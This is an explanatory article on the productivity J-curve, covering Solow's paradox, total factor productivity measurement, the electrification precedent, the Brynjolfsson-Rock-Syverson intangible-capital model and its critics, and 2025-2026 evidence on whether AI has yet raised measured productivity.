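# The productivity J-curve and forecasts of AI's economic impact

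## Solow's paradox and what productivity statistics count

The productivity J-curve is a theory of how official statistics mismeasure productivity growth when a major new technology spreads. Firms put a great deal of work into training, reorganisation and new processes, and the statistics miss much of it. According to the theory, this makes the figures understate growth in the early years and overstate it later. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson developed the idea between 2017 and 2021 with artificial intelligence in mind, but the puzzle behind it began with computers a generation earlier.

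In *We'd Better Watch Out*, the MIT economist Robert Solow (1987) reviewed a book on American manufacturing by Stephen Cohen and John Zysman. Cohen and Zysman believed that programmable automation had revolutionized the factory, but wrote that they did not need to show a break in productivity growth. Solow called this a cop-out. He observed that everyone felt there had been a technological revolution, yet productivity growth had slowed, even in Japan. "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics," he wrote. Economists have argued about this mismatch, known as Solow's paradox, ever since.

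Thirty years later the paradox came back with AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2019), first presented at a conference in 2017, compares progress in AI with productivity growth. The error rate of software that labels photographs fell from over 30 percent in 2010 to under 5 percent in 2016, roughly the human level. But American output per hour grew by only 1.3 percent a year from 2005 to 2016, less than half the 2.8 percent of 1995 to 2004. Productivity growth also slowed in twenty-eight of the twenty-nine other countries in the OECD's data, and leaving out the recession years of 2008 and 2009 makes little difference.

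### Two measures of productivity

Whether those trends really conflict depends on what the statistics count. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) measures labour productivity as real output (output adjusted for price changes) per hour worked. This ratio can rise simply because workers have more equipment, an increase in capital per hour worked that economists call capital deepening.

Total factor productivity (TFP) leaves that effect out. It is the part of output growth that growth in measured capital and labour does not explain, and economists find it by subtraction:

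TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share × capital growth) − (labour's share × growth in hours)

The shares are the fractions of income that go to the owners of capital and to workers. Using them as weights assumes that markets are competitive, so that each input earns what it adds to output. Suppose output grows by 3 percent in a year, capital by 4 percent and hours by 1 percent, and capital receives 40 percent of income and labour 60 percent. Capital then accounts for 1.6 points of growth and labour for 0.6, which leaves TFP growth of 0.8 percent. Labour productivity grows by 2 percent, the 3 percent rise in output less the 1 percent rise in hours. Of that, 1.2 points come from capital deepening and 0.8 from TFP.

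Economists often call this remainder the Solow residual. In 1956 Moses Abramovitz called it a "measure of our ignorance", which is fair because technology is not the only thing that changes it. Inputs that statisticians fail to count raise the residual, as better technology does, and outputs they fail to count lower it. It also rises in busy years when firms run their machines for longer, so some researchers prefer utilisation-adjusted TFP, which corrects for how intensively workers and machines are used.

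### A year of retraining

Uncounted inputs and outputs matter most when a general-purpose technology arrives, meaning one that is widely used, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Steam power is the classic example. Its most important early use was pumping water out of coal mines, but it later drove factory machinery, ships and railways, and the railways needed standard time to run their schedules. Electricity and computers are also general-purpose technologies, and Brynjolfsson and his co-authors argue that AI is one too.

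Firms rarely gain much from such a technology just by buying and installing it. They also need intangible capital, meaning lasting productive assets without physical form, such as staff skills, redesigned processes and software. Building these assets takes working time, which productivity statistics count as an input even when they don't count the assets as output.

An imaginary insurer has 100 employees who each work 2,000 hours a year and together produce $20 million of output, or $100 an hour. The firm adopts a new claims system. For a year its staff spend a fifth of their time learning the system and rewriting procedures, and output falls to $16 million. Hours have not changed, so measured labour productivity drops to $80 an hour. But the staff have also produced new skills and a better way of handling claims. If these are worth the $4 million of lost output, the firm really produced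 $20 million, as before, and its productivity never fell. The following year everyone returns to claims and output reaches $22 million, or $110 an hour. Measured productivity rises by 37.5 percent that year, although the true gain is 10 percent.

If the insurer had spent the $4 million on software, the national accounts would have recorded an investment. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US accounts, has widened its definition of investment over time. In 2013 it added research and development and entertainment, literary and artistic originals, grouping them with software as "intellectual property products". It had previously treated spending on these additions as an input that production uses up, like electricity. The BEA (2013) justified the change by arguing that these products last for years, are used repeatedly in production and have owners who can establish their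 rights.

The national accounts still leave out many intangible assets. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, the working paper behind their 2021 article, name new business processes, managerial experience and worker training among the intangibles that the accounts do not readily capture. Advertising is also left out. Rachel Soloveichik, in *Entertainment Originals As Capital Assets*, a BEA presentation, lists it with raw materials as a current expense. A claims handler's training plainly meets the BEA's test of durability. Ownership is harder to establish, since the handler can resign and take the skills along, and a reorganised claims department has no market price that a statistician could look up. These are understandable reasons for leaving such assets out, but the productivity figures still include the hours spent creating them.

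### How factories took to electricity

The best-known precedent for a long wait is the electric dynamo, whose benefits also took decades to appear. The economic historian Paul David compared the computer to the dynamo in *Computer and Dynamo* and again in a better-known 1990 article.

In a steam-powered factory of the 1880s, one engine turned a long metal shaft under the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shaft, regardless of what order suited the work. The whole network turned all day even if only a few machines were in use, and a broken engine could stop the entire plant.

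Early electric motors changed little of this. Owners typically put a large motor where the engine had been and kept the shafts and belts; at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. Some factories then split the machinery into groups, each with its own short shaft and motor. Eventually engineers gave every machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines to suit the flow of materials, which made effective assembly lines possible. This arrangement took up to thirty years to become common. At least half of American factories had no electric power until 1919, about three decades after the shift to alternating-current systems made it practical.

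Productivity growth picked up at about the expected time. In the data Devine reproduces, output per hour in manufacturing rose by 12 percent between 1909 and 1919, and by 72 percent between 1919 and 1929. Output per unit of capital fell by 18 percent in the first decade, as factories added capital faster than they increased output, and rose by 52 percent in the second. If labour's share of income was about two-thirds, these figures imply almost no TFP growth in the 1910s and about 5 percent a year in the 1920s.

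The redesign of the factory floor is well documented, but its share of the 1920s boom is much less certain, because much of the evidence is timing. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), a study of manufacturers in North Carolina, points out that the destruction of the original census returns left economists with little data on individual factories. They cannot use national totals to separate the effect of electric motors from other changes in American industry after the First World War.

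### Four explanations for the paradox

The 2017 conference paper considers four ways to reconcile exciting technology with weak productivity statistics. One is false hopes, meaning that the technology may be less important than its admirers think. Nuclear power never became too cheap to meter, and in 1967 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected the problem of artificial intelligence to be substantially solved within a generation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond with a calculation about self-driving vehicles. If these cut the number of American drivers from 3.5 million to 1.5 million, the private sector could produce the same output with 120 million workers instead of 122 million. Labour productivity would rise by 1.7 percent, or 0.17 percentage points a year over a decade, from this one application. The calculation shows only that large effects are possible.

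Mismeasurement would mean that the gains have already arrived but the statistics have missed them. The idea has some appeal because people spend hours on free online services that add little to GDP. But statisticians missed benefits in earlier periods too, so mismeasurement can explain a slowdown only if the omissions have grown. Several studies of the post-2004 slowdown found that they had not grown nearly enough. Similarly, David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, found that the economy's shift towards services and other activities whose output is hard to measure explained only about 12 percent of the earlier slowdown that puzzled Solow.

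A few firms may also capture the gains while rivals waste resources competing for them. Two of the most profitable early uses of AI were targeting online advertisements and automated trading, where one firm's gain is often another's loss. The productivity gap between leading and average firms had also widened. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors accept this evidence but doubt that the waste could be large enough to cancel the benefits for the whole economy, and unequal gains alone would not cancel them.

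They prefer the explanation of implementation lags, in which an economy needs time to accumulate enough of a new technology to matter, and firms need time to invent and install whatever makes it useful. Computers reached their long-run level of about 5 percent of business equipment only in the late 1980s, more than twenty-five years after the invention of the integrated circuit, so Solow was writing just as they became a noticeable part of the capital stock. Jack Triplett's *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (1999) lists their small share first among the proposed explanations. Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt found that the productivity benefits of firms' computer investments kept growing for about seven years. Companies that installed large planning systems usually spent several times more on redesigning processes and training people than on the hardware and software.

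Lags are an appealing explanation because they allow both halves of the paradox to be true. Investors can respond to a technology's possible effects before those effects appear in the statistics. To answer the pessimists, the 2017 paper also tested whether slow growth in one ten-year period since 1948 predicted slow growth in the next. Past growth explained under 1 percent of the variation in labour productivity growth and no more than 3 percent for TFP. The test had little chance of finding a pattern, since 68 years contain fewer than seven separate decades. Still, the result suggests that a decade of slow growth is only weak evidence against faster growth in the next, though it gives no reason to expect an improvement.

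History gives the lag explanation more support, but the evidence is mixed. American labour productivity grew slowly for about twenty-five years before accelerating in 1915, and again before accelerating in 1995. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors regard the later acceleration as at least a partial resolution of Solow's paradox. Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues are less convinced. In *Return of the Solow Paradox?* (2014), they compared manufacturing industries that invested heavily in computers with those that did not. Once they excluded the industries that make computers, the heavy investors gained only a few percentage points in the late 1990s and had lost that advantage by 2009. Where output per worker did rise faster, output was falling relative to other industries and employment was falling even more, whereas a technology that cuts costs would normally be expected to increase output. The study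 covers only manufacturing, so computers may have raised productivity elsewhere, but it makes the computer age a weaker precedent than the national figures suggest.

Early productivity figures would be disappointing whether a technology's benefits were delayed or the hopes for it were false. Whether AI should take as long as electricity did is a separate question. David also thought it misleading to treat the explanations as rivals, because the move to a new technology could be slow and costly, and the disruption could itself make output harder to measure.

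The J-curve offers a specific mechanism for that suggestion. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that the benefits come late and that, in the meantime, firms produce intangible capital that the statistics do not count as output, so true productivity growth is higher than measured growth. The 2017 paper gives a rough example using self-driving vehicles, which attracted about $80 billion of investment between 2014 and 2017, with almost nothing yet on sale. If all of that money had paid for labour, it would have lowered measured labour productivity growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

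The error later changes sign. When the imaginary insurer's output rises to $22 million, part of the increase is a return on the training, just as part of a factory's output is a return on its machines. Because statisticians never recorded the training as capital, they credit that return to TFP. The figures therefore understate productivity growth in the early period, called the investment phase, and overstate it in the later harvest phase. Which phase an economy is in depends on how fast new intangible investment is growing compared with the stock firms have already built.

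## The 2021 model and its estimates for computers and software

Brynjolfsson and colleagues made that comparison precise by extending the usual TFP calculation to an economy that also produces and uses unmeasured intangible capital. True output is then measured output plus unmeasured intangible investment, and true TFP growth has two parts:

true TFP growth = (1 − η)(gA − s·gU) + η·gI

The symbol η (eta) stands for unmeasured investment's share of true output, and gA for measured TFP growth. Unmeasured investment grows at the rate gI, and the stock it builds grows at the rate gU. The income that this stock earns, as a fraction of measured output, is s. The formula removes the growth that comes from a larger intangible stock (s·gU) and adds the growth in unmeasured investment. Subtracting true growth from measured growth leaves the error:

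Δ = η(gA − gI) + (1 − η)·s·gU

When Δ is negative, official figures understate TFP growth.

### Two illustrative years

Suppose an economy has measured output of 100 and measured TFP growth of 1 percent in both an early year and a late one. Its intangible capital earns 10 percent a year and never wears out.

| | Early year | Late year |
|---|---|---|
| Unmeasured investment | 2, growing 50% | 5, growing 3% |
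| Intangible stock | 4, growing 50% | 62.5, growing 8% |
| Measured TFP growth | 1% | 1% |
| Error (Δ) | −0.76 points | +0.38 points |
| True TFP growth | 1.76% | 0.62% |

In the early year, η is 2/102, or about 0.02. Unmeasured investment grows 49 points faster than measured TFP, so the missing output lowers measured growth by 0.96 points. The stock is still small, earning only 0.4, and its growth adds back 0.20 points. By the late year, firms invest more, but this investment grows only slightly faster than measured TFP, so the missing output lowers measured growth by only about 0.10 points. The stock now earns 6.25, and its growth adds 0.48 points.

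With no depreciation, the formula simplifies to η(gA + 10% − gI), so the error here changes sign when growth in unmeasured investment falls below 11 percent a year. The harvest phase can therefore begin while firms are still increasing their spending on training and reorganisation.

True TFP rises in both years. The J-curve describes an error in measured growth rates, and a country could go through the whole curve without its true productivity falling. The measured level of TFP also recovers later than the measured growth rate. If official figures have understated growth for twenty years, they will still put the level too low when the harvest phase starts, and it takes years of overstated growth to close the gap.

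Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the algebra does not guarantee a J shape. They expect one because firms must build a new kind of asset before they can use it, so investment is large at first compared with the existing stock. But the errors could offset each other, for instance if firms used their intangible capital mainly to produce more intangible capital. The name comes from international trade, where a country's trade balance often worsens after its currency falls, then improves. The economist Larry Summers suggested the resemblance.

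"The Productivity J-Curve" uses a slightly different formula for its estimates. Statisticians usually calculate capital's share of income as whatever labour does not receive, which mixes the returns on intangibles with those on machines and buildings. The formula allows for this and assumes that intangible capital grows as fast as measured capital (gK), which gives an error of η(gA + gK − gI). Official figures therefore understate TFP growth whenever the growth rate of unmeasured investment (gI) exceeds the sum of the growth rates of measured capital and measured TFP (gA).

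### Inferring intangibles from share prices

Official data cover most of that formula but not unmeasured investment, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues inferred from the stock market. A firm that buys computers and trains engineers to use them lists only the computers on its balance sheet, but investors should be willing to pay for the training too. If firms with an extra $1 million of computers are typically worth an extra $10 million, the intangible multiplier is 10, and each dollar of computers comes with nine dollars of intangibles that are missing from the accounts. The method assumes that this ratio also applies to new investment, so that unmeasured investment rises and falls with measured investment.

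"The Productivity J-Curve" estimates the multiplier for research and development directly, by comparing the market value of American listed companies with their total assets and accumulated research spending. The data cover 1962 to 2017 and include almost 269,000 annual observations. Each dollar of total assets was associated with about one dollar of market value, and each dollar of research capital with between $2.16 and $2.84, depending on whether the comparison was across all companies, within an industry or within the same company over time. Adding a proxy for organisational capital, built from firms' selling and administrative expenses, lowered the range for research capital to between $1.51 and $1.95, presumably because the proxy captured some of the same intangibles.

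They had no comparable company data for computers, so they assumed a multiplier of 10 for both hardware and software. They based this mainly on 2002 work by Brynjolfsson, Hitt and Shinkyu Yang, which found about $12 of market value for each dollar of computer capital. That estimate had a standard error of $4, so its 95 percent range was roughly $4 to $20. The largest adjustments in the 2021 article therefore depend on a multiplier that its authors chose from a wide range.

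| Type of measured capital | Intangible multiplier | Adjustment to the TFP level |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | About 2 to 3, estimated | −1.6% (end of 2017) |
| Computer hardware | 10, assumed | +3.2% (end of 2016) |
| Software | 10, assumed | +12.4% (start of 2017) |
| Combined | | +15.9% (end of 2017) |

The published article's abstract attributes the combined figure to hardware and software. That figure is the sum of errors over about fifty years, so official statistics would have understated TFP growth by an average of around 0.3 percentage points a year.

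The multiplier for research is the best supported, but the uncounted investment that accompanies research has almost no effect on measured productivity growth. Companies have increased their research spending fairly steadily for decades, so the uncounted investment and the uncounted returns nearly cancel. A J-curve therefore requires a surge in uncounted investment, not just a large stock of uncounted capital.

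Software investment surged, and with a multiplier of 10, official figures understated TFP growth by as much as 1.25 percentage points a year at the end of the 1990s. The error had almost disappeared by 2010 but was back to 0.30 points by the end of 2016. Hardware is further along the J-curve. Firms slowed their purchases after the dot-com crash and again in the Great Recession, and by the end of the data official figures were overstating growth by about 0.3 points a year. This modest effect is the clearest case of a harvest phase in the American estimates.

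Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tried multipliers of 5, 3 and 2. They describe the software adjustment as notable even at these lower values, though it would be much smaller. A multiplier of 2 implies one dollar of unmeasured intangibles instead of nine, which would cut the 12.4 percent to between 1 and 2 percent.

### A deeper slowdown after 2004

On these estimates, the J-curve does not explain the weak growth in American productivity since 2004, because adjusting for intangibles makes the slowdown larger. Measured TFP grew by 1.63 percent a year from 1995 to 2004 and by 0.40 percent a year from 2005 to 2017, a slowdown of 1.23 percentage points. Adjusted growth fell from 2.20 percent to 0.71 percent, a slowdown of 1.49 points. Official statistics understated growth in both periods, but by more during the computer boom of the 1990s. Adjusted TFP was already 11.3 percent above the official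 level at the end of 2004, so most of the 15.9 percent gap had opened before the slowdown began.

In a 2022 presentation of the joint work, Syverson said the J-curve did not explain the slowdown. Readers of popular accounts could easily miss this. *Why Hasn’t Technology Sped Up Productivity?*, an article about the 2018 version of the research from Chicago Booth, Syverson's business school, offers the J-curve as an answer to its title question and leaves out the deeper slowdown.

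If measured TFP had kept growing at its pace from before the slowdown, with the same labour and capital, American GDP would have been about $3.5 trillion higher at the end of 2017. Unmeasured intangibles may well be worth trillions of dollars too, but they do not account for that shortfall.

### How much AI investment would explain weak growth?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues then made a much rougher calculation for AI. American GDP grew by 2.72 percent a year from 2000 to 2007 and by 2.17 percent from 2010 to 2017. With GDP at $19.5 trillion, the difference of 0.55 points comes to $107 billion. By one estimate, companies' measured investment in AI was between $26 billion and $39 billion in 2016. Unmeasured investment of 2.7 to 4.1 times the measured amount would have accounted for the $107 billion. The researchers considered this "not implausible", given that earlier research had found about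 $12 of market value for every dollar of computer capital.

The economists calculated how much unmeasured investment would explain the shortfall, but they had no evidence that firms had made it. Chicago Booth blurred this distinction by reporting that intangible investment in AI may have accounted for the 0.55 percent of "lost" output. The calculation also makes it too easy for AI to explain the shortfall, because unmeasured investment of $107 billion raises the level of output by 0.55 percent but adds 0.55 percentage points to growth only if there was almost none the year before. To make up the shortfall every year from 2010 to 2017, unmeasured investment would have had to rise by about $107 billion each year. The economists doubted that AI could explain much of the weakness before 2017, because firms had invested so little in it.

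Syverson's 2022 slides give a similar figure for Australia. If each dollar of the country's $1.9 billion of AI investment came with about five dollars of intangibles, true GDP would be 0.4 percent higher than the official figure. This estimate is for the level of output, so it avoids the problem with growth rates, but the five dollars is again an assumption.

### Can share prices measure intangibles?

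A company may be worth more than its measured assets because it faces little competition. If a software firm can charge high prices because customers have no alternative, investors will pay for those future profits, and the J-curve method will count them as intangible capital. The model excludes this possibility by assuming perfect competition. Crouzet and Eberly (2023), in *Rents and Intangible Capital*, instead divided the gap between companies' valuations and their investment into the value of intangibles, monopoly profits from physical capital and monopoly profits from intangibles. They found that intangibles matter a good deal, especially in fast-growing sectors, and warned against attributing the gap to monopoly alone. But if some of the monopoly profits come from intangibles, a high multiplier may reflect the market power that intangibles bring as well as what firms spent to build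 them.

The estimates for research give some reason to doubt that monopoly profits explain the results. Investors valued each dollar of total assets at about a dollar, which would be surprising if monopoly profits inflated the value of everything companies own. The research multiplier also stayed above 2 when Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared each company with itself over time, so permanent differences between dominant firms and others cannot explain all of it. Neither test helps much with software, for which they had no company data, and some software companies have market power.

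Overpriced shares would create a similar problem. The method requires investors to value companies correctly on average, but the research multiplier varied substantially from year to year, and some of that variation may reflect changes in investors' mood. *The Intangible Gap* (2026) documents a large increase in uncertainty about the value of listed companies' intangible capital, which makes it harder to defend using one multiplier for several decades.

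A changing multiplier could also alter the result for the slowdown. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors point out that if firms needed more intangibles per dollar of software after 2004 than before, the statistics would have missed more growth in the later period. The change would have to be very large to remove the slowdown altogether. The adjustment adds 0.57 percentage points a year to growth before 2005 and 0.31 points afterwards, and the later figure would have to rise to 1.80 points.

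They also acknowledge that the method misses intangibles that do not accompany measured capital. This gap may matter more for AI than it did for earlier software, because companies often rent AI tools by subscription and record the cost as an ordinary expense. A law firm that retrains its staff to use a rented AI model, for example, builds intangible capital without buying any measured capital.

### Other estimates

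Crouzet and Eberly (2021), in *Intangibles, markups, and the measurement of productivity growth*, reached a very different conclusion about the slowdown. They allowed firms to charge more than their costs. The resulting profits raise capital's measured share of income, so the usual calculation gives capital too much weight. Because capital has grown faster than hours worked, this makes TFP growth look too low. They also counted as investment some of the professional, administrative and management services that firms buy. The prices of these services rose faster than those of measured capital goods, so official figures overstate the growth of the capital stock, which lowers measured TFP growth further.

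Measured TFP growth fell from 1.11 percent a year before 1997 to 0.62 percent afterwards. In one of Crouzet and Eberly's corrected series, it fell only to 0.95 percent, and overall they attribute between one-third and two-thirds of the decline to the two errors together. This suggests that intangibles can help explain weak productivity growth, but not through a J-curve. They assumed that measured and unmeasured investment grow at the same rate, which rules out the surge that a J-curve requires. They also split the data at 1997, in the middle of the boom that Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared with later years. When Crouzet and Eberly moved the split to 2000, the share of the decline they could explain fell from two-thirds to one-half.

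Belgian tax records allow estimates that don't rely on share prices. Firms report their yearly sales to each business customer, and Bijnens, Konings and Putseys (2025), in *Unveiling the J-curve*, used these reports to add up what each firm bought from sellers of software, research, design, advertising and training between 2002 and 2019. About 97,000 of 200,000 firms had at least one year when such spending was at least three times its average in other years. The economists compared firms after their first such spike with firms whose spike came at least seven years later. Conventional accounting understated the investing firms' TFP by about 3 percent over seven years, while measured TFP grew by about 1 percent a year. The error was largest in small and young firms.

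This is useful evidence about the size of the error, but it is not a full test of the theory. Bijnens and colleagues calculated both the conventional and the corrected TFP figures, so their method partly builds in a gap between the two after a spending spike. On the separate question of whether the spending created productive assets, they estimate that an extra euro of intangible capital added about 98 cents of output, compared with 16 cents for an extra euro of tangible capital. Their data also leave out work that firms do in-house, except for research. Invoices would have recorded almost none of the imaginary insurer's investment, for example.

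The 2021 article had to assume a value for the software multiplier. *The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective* (Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues, 2026) focuses on re-estimating it, applying the market-value method to listed companies in France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States from 2006 to 2020. It found that official US figures understated TFP growth by up to 1.4 percentage points a year because of software alone, and by 1.6 points in 2019 when research and organisational capital were included. The comparable peak in the 2021 estimates for the years after 2006 was 0.7 points. Research again made little difference. The errors were much smaller in Japan and the three European countries, although British figures for organisational capital show a J-curve, with growth understated by up to 0.8 points and then overstated after 2018.

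The researchers inferred how much software each company owned, mostly by multiplying its total assets by the average share of software in its industry. Two equally large firms in the same industry would therefore appear to have similar amounts even if only one had invested heavily in software. When a country's multiplier came out below 1, which would imply negative hidden investment, the researchers replaced it with the higher figure for all five countries together. They report that setting those multipliers to 1 instead does not change their conclusions. The American estimates did not need this correction.

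If Bounfour and colleagues are right, the United States was still in the investment phase when their data ended in 2020, with almost no sign of a harvest from software. Their data start too late to show whether the adjustment would still make the productivity slowdown after 2004 look larger.

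## What firms and national statistics show about AI so far

The most detailed evidence on whether adopting AI begins with a loss comes from American factories. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses data on manufacturers in 2017 and 2021, collected with the US Census Bureau. Brynjolfsson is one of its four authors. The surveys covered tens of thousands of businesses and ended before the release of ChatGPT, so they concern industrial uses of AI, such as inspecting parts with cameras, rather than chatbots. A companion article, *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026), found that only 22.8 percent of about 28,500 plants used any AI in 2021, and that adoption was far lower after accounting for how intensively each plant used it.

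Comparing plants that adopted AI with those that didn't could hide a productivity loss, because well-run plants may be more likely to adopt it. For example, a plant that starts 10 percent more productive than its rivals and loses 8 percent to AI would still look slightly more productive than them. According to MIT Sloan's summary, McElheran and colleagues found that productivity fell by 1.33 percentage points at businesses that adopted AI, after allowing for differences such as size, age and existing technology. When they then corrected for the tendency of firms that expect high returns to adopt early, the estimated loss grew to around 60 points.

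The second figure is hard to believe for a typical adopter. It would mean losing roughly half its productivity, which few factories could survive for long. One statistical correction also makes the estimate about forty-five times larger. The direction of the effect is more credible than its size. The April 2025 version of the paper describes its evidence as causal. The December revision, which McElheran and colleagues still mark as preliminary, reports "significant initial productivity losses" followed by medium-term gains.

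Older businesses lost the most. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* attributes about a third of their losses to some of them giving up structured management practices, such as tracking production targets. Firms with a growth strategy lost less. McElheran told MIT Sloan that AI "isn't plug-and-play" and that the changes it requires cause friction, particularly at established firms. This fits the history of electrification, when factories laid out around a steam engine had the most to rearrange.

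Plants that had adopted AI before 2017 later grew faster than others, on average, provided that they survived the early losses. This result can't be applied directly to a whole economy because it leaves out the plants that closed. If two out of ten adopters with equal output close and the other eight increase their output by 10 percent, the ten plants together produce 12 percent less than before. The closures may also free workers for better jobs elsewhere, which a study of surviving plants would not measure either.

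### Real losses and statistical errors

The title of the Census study refers to "J-curve(s)", and the plural is useful because a dip in a factory's performance differs from the measurement error that the 2021 model describes. The imaginary insurer's accounts showed $16 million of output in its year of retraining, but it lost nothing, because the new skills were worth the $4 million of missing output. If the staff had learned the system badly and the skills were worth only $1 million, the accounts would have shown the same $16 million, but the insurer would have lost $3 million.

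McElheran and colleagues attribute the losses they found to costly adjustment and "not just mismeasurement". Adopters held more partly finished goods, bought more industrial robots and cut jobs, which suggests they were disrupting and rebuilding their production lines. National accounts already count changes in inventories and purchases of robots as investment, so neither is hidden output. The study therefore supports one part of the J-curve theory, that a new technology needs expensive changes before it brings gains. It provides much less evidence on whether those changes create enough uncounted capital to distort national productivity figures.

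It also isn't clear how well the result applies to generative AI. Reorganising an assembly line is expensive, while an office worker can open a chatbot in a browser, so the early loss may be smaller. The gain may also be smaller if firms add the tool and change nothing else.

### Few executives have noticed an effect

For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. About 70 percent of firms had adopted AI, but nine in ten executives said it had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. The survey ran from November 2025 to January 2026, according to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, so the answers cover almost all of 2025.

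Those answers are hard to reconcile with AI having had a large effect on national productivity by then. If the remaining tenth of firms produced a tenth of output, they would have needed an average gain of 5 percent to raise productivity across the economy by half a percent. The effect could be larger if the firms that benefited were unusually large, or if executives overlooked gains as small as half a percent, which are easy to miss when sales, prices and staffing are all changing.

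The survey does not clearly support the J-curve either. If most adopters were in the early dip that the J-curve predicts, more of them would probably report that productivity had fallen. Perhaps the typical firm has bought AI tools but not yet tried to reorganise around them, so both the dip and the later gains are still to come.

Executives expect larger effects. Yotzov and colleagues report that, on average, executives predicted AI would raise productivity at their firms by 1.4 percent over the next three years, with output rising by 0.8 percent and employment falling by 0.7 percent. The productivity gain is a little under half a percentage point a year, which would be a noticeable addition to American productivity growth. But executives' predictions about a new technology are weak evidence, and employees in the same research expected AI to increase employment by 0.5 percent.

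### The claim that the harvest had begun

In February 2026, just after those interviews ended, Brynjolfsson gave a much more optimistic account of the national data in the *Financial Times*. He wrote that the United States was moving from the investment phase into a harvest phase, in which earlier work on AI was starting to appear in measured output. He estimated that American productivity had grown by about 2.7 percent in 2025. His main argument was that new figures showed far fewer jobs than statisticians had first reported, while output had stayed strong.

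Brynjolfsson is an authority on the J-curve, but he also has a financial interest in the subject because he co-founded Workhelix, a firm that advises companies on adopting AI. That interest is a reason to check his estimate against the official figures, which came out soon afterwards.

He was right about the direction of the revision. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) lowered its estimates of hours worked in every quarter from the second quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025 and left output unchanged, which raised measured productivity. But its first annual figure for productivity growth in 2025 was 2.2 percent, and by August 2026 the BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put it at 2.1 percent. That is well above the 1.5 percent a year of the previous business cycle, from 2007 to 2019, but equal to the average since 1947. Growth in 2024 was 3.0 percent, so if the payoff from AI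 started in 2025, it started in a year when productivity growth slowed.

Productivity growth varies widely from quarter to quarter. Output per hour grew at an annual rate of 5.2 percent in the third quarter of 2025, then 1.6 percent, 0.8 percent and 1.4 percent in the next three quarters. Growth then picked up again, as Newsroom America reported in *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). An annual rate shows what would happen if a quarter's growth continued for a year, so the actual increase in those three months was about 0.9 percent. A BLS article, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, compares the third quarter of 2026 with the same quarter a year earlier. On that steadier measure, productivity was growing at the same pace as in 2025.

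Productivity in manufacturing, the industry in the Census study, grew more slowly, at an annual rate of 0.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026 and an average of 0.5 percent a year between late 2019 and mid-2026. Any gains among early adopters of industrial AI have been too small or too concentrated to lift productivity across the whole sector.

### Capital, the business cycle and revisions

Labour productivity is a poor measure of what AI has done, because it includes capital deepening. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) separates capital deepening from TFP and from changes in labour composition (the mix of workers by age, education and sex). An economy with more experienced and better-educated workers should produce more per hour even with the same technology.

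| Private nonfarm businesses | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity growth | 3.0% | 2.2% |
| From capital deepening | 1.1 points | 0.9 points |
| From labour composition | 0.3 points | 0.4 points |
| From TFP | 1.5 points | 0.8 points |

The parts don't add up exactly because of rounding. TFP growth nearly halved in 2025, which explains most of the slowdown in labour productivity. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, correctly concluded that capital spending, including spending on AI, contributed more to growth in 2025 than efficiency did. But capital's contribution also fell slightly, and total capital grew by 2.7 percent, the same as in 2024, so a surge of AI investment does not explain why 2025 was a good year.

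The figures are more favourable to AI when 2025 is compared with the years before the pandemic. Labour productivity grew 0.7 percentage points faster in 2025 than its average for 2007 to 2019. TFP growth rose only 0.2 points, from 0.6 to 0.8 percent, so most of the improvement came from capital deepening and labour composition. Even if AI caused all of the improvement in TFP, the measured effect was small. AI may also have contributed through capital, since data centres and software give each worker more equipment. The BLS cannot yet say how much, because its preliminary figures for 2025 divide capital into 6 broad types instead of the usual 90.

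Economists who replied to the harvest claim relied mainly on TFP. Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist at Oxford, cited utilisation-adjusted TFP growth of only 0.2 percent. The BLS does not adjust its figure of 0.8 percent for utilisation, so if Frey's number is right, much of that growth may reflect the business cycle. However, the two figures come from different calculations. Economists also have to infer utilisation from indirect signs such as the length of the working week, so an estimate for a single year is uncertain. Frey's figure is better evidence that there was no large technological gain than that growth was exactly 0.2 percent.

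Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD likewise found no gain in TFP that would support the claim. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, took a middle position, crediting AI with a modest part of the improvement in productivity. Furman's view fits the official data best, but the data do not show that AI caused even a modest gain. National TFP figures combine the effects of new technology with those of economies of scale, movements of workers between firms and other factors.

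A general-purpose technology should eventually bring gains to many industries. In the BLS estimates for 2025, published on 20 November 2026, TFP rose in only 7 of 19 major industries, led by wholesale trade, according to Targeted News Service. One would expect more industries to improve if AI were already bringing gains across the economy. The count does not rule out gains from AI, because it gives small industries the same weight as large ones, and a bad year for demand could hide an improvement in technology. The industry figures are not directly comparable with the national ones because they treat purchased materials and services as inputs.

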